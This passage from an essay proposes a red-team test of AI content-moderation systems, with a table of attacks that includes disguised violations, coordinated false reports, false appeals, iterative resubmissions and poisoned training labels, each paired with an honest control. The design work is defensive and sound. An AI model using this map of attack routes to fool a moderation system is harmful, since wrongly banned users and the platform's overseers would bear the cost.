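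Neither the company's figures nor the employees' complaints measure resistance to manipulation. The 13% figure compares AI with human reviewers but doesn't measure how either performed against people trying to fool them. In the rebuttal study, accuracy before an attack was a poor predictor of accuracy afterwards. Repro Uncensored's count also wouldn't separate accounts that a guardian removed after a campaign of false reports from those removed through ordinary error.

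Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they urge Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) and call for regular audits based on actual performance. A transparency report or an audit under the EU's Digital Services Act could serve the same purpose if it separated attacks from ordinary errors. Totals of removals and successful appeals wouldn't be enough. For example, a rise in successful appeals could mean that the guardian was making more mistakes, that reviewers had become fairer or that more people were winning by lying.

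### A test of governance quality under attack

A useful test would cover the whole system, including its accounts, thresholds, reviewers and appeal process. Testers could run it on a copy of the platform so that no real user loses an account. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases belong to the test, since they would probably take more care with them.

Before the attacks begin, people who know the community's rules would label a set of violating posts and a set of permitted ones, setting aside any they disagree on. Testers would then measure missed violations and wrongful penalties, first without an attack and then during each one. They would report results separately for any person, group or subject under attack, because the platform-wide average would barely change.

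A test needs to pair each attack with an honest counterpart, such as an honest appeal for each false one. A guardian that ignores every appeal will resist all the false ones, so a test without honest appeals would give it a high score even though it can't correct its mistakes.

| Point of contact | Attack | Honest control |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Disguised violations, and permitted posts altered to trigger a flag | Puns, dialect and quoted abuse |
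| Repeated submissions | Revisions based on the guardian's answers | People correcting a post it removed |
| Reports and votes | Coordinated reports against permitted posts | Many genuine reports of one violation |
| Arguments and appeals | False objections to correct decisions | True objections to wrong decisions |
| Training data | False labels | Correct labels for new slang |

At least one attack should combine several of these, as a determined group would.

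The testers should also state the attacker's resources, such as 50 accounts (half of them more than six months old), 10,000 submissions, $20,000 and 60 days. Repeating the test with a tenth as much and ten times as much would show how quickly the guardian gets worse as attackers' resources grow, which is more useful than a single rate. Following Chouldechova and colleagues, the testers should define success in advance and report the judge's errors separately for each guardian and each kind of attack.

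Test results should include recovery time because a small, long-lasting failure can do more harm than a large, brief one. An attack that causes five wrongful bans a day for two months affects about 300 people, while one that causes 40 a day for three days affects 120. Testers should record how long the operator took to notice the attack, how long the guardian took to return to its earlier error rates, and how long wrongly banned users waited to get their accounts back.

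Such a test would require many trials. Five points of contact, two directions of error and three budgets make 30 combinations, so running 200 trials of each would take 6,000 trials, not counting any honest controls. Even then, an attack that failed in all 200 trials could still have a true success rate of about 1.5%, because an attack with that rate would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time.

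Publishing the results might also help attackers. The testers could release the rates, budgets and recovery times but keep the successful attacks private until the operator has fixed the weaknesses.

Test results would go out of date whenever the operator changed the model. According to The Decoder, Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. The platform may look the same to users after such a change, but an attack that failed against the old model might work on the new one. The operator would therefore need to rerun at least the adaptive part of the test.
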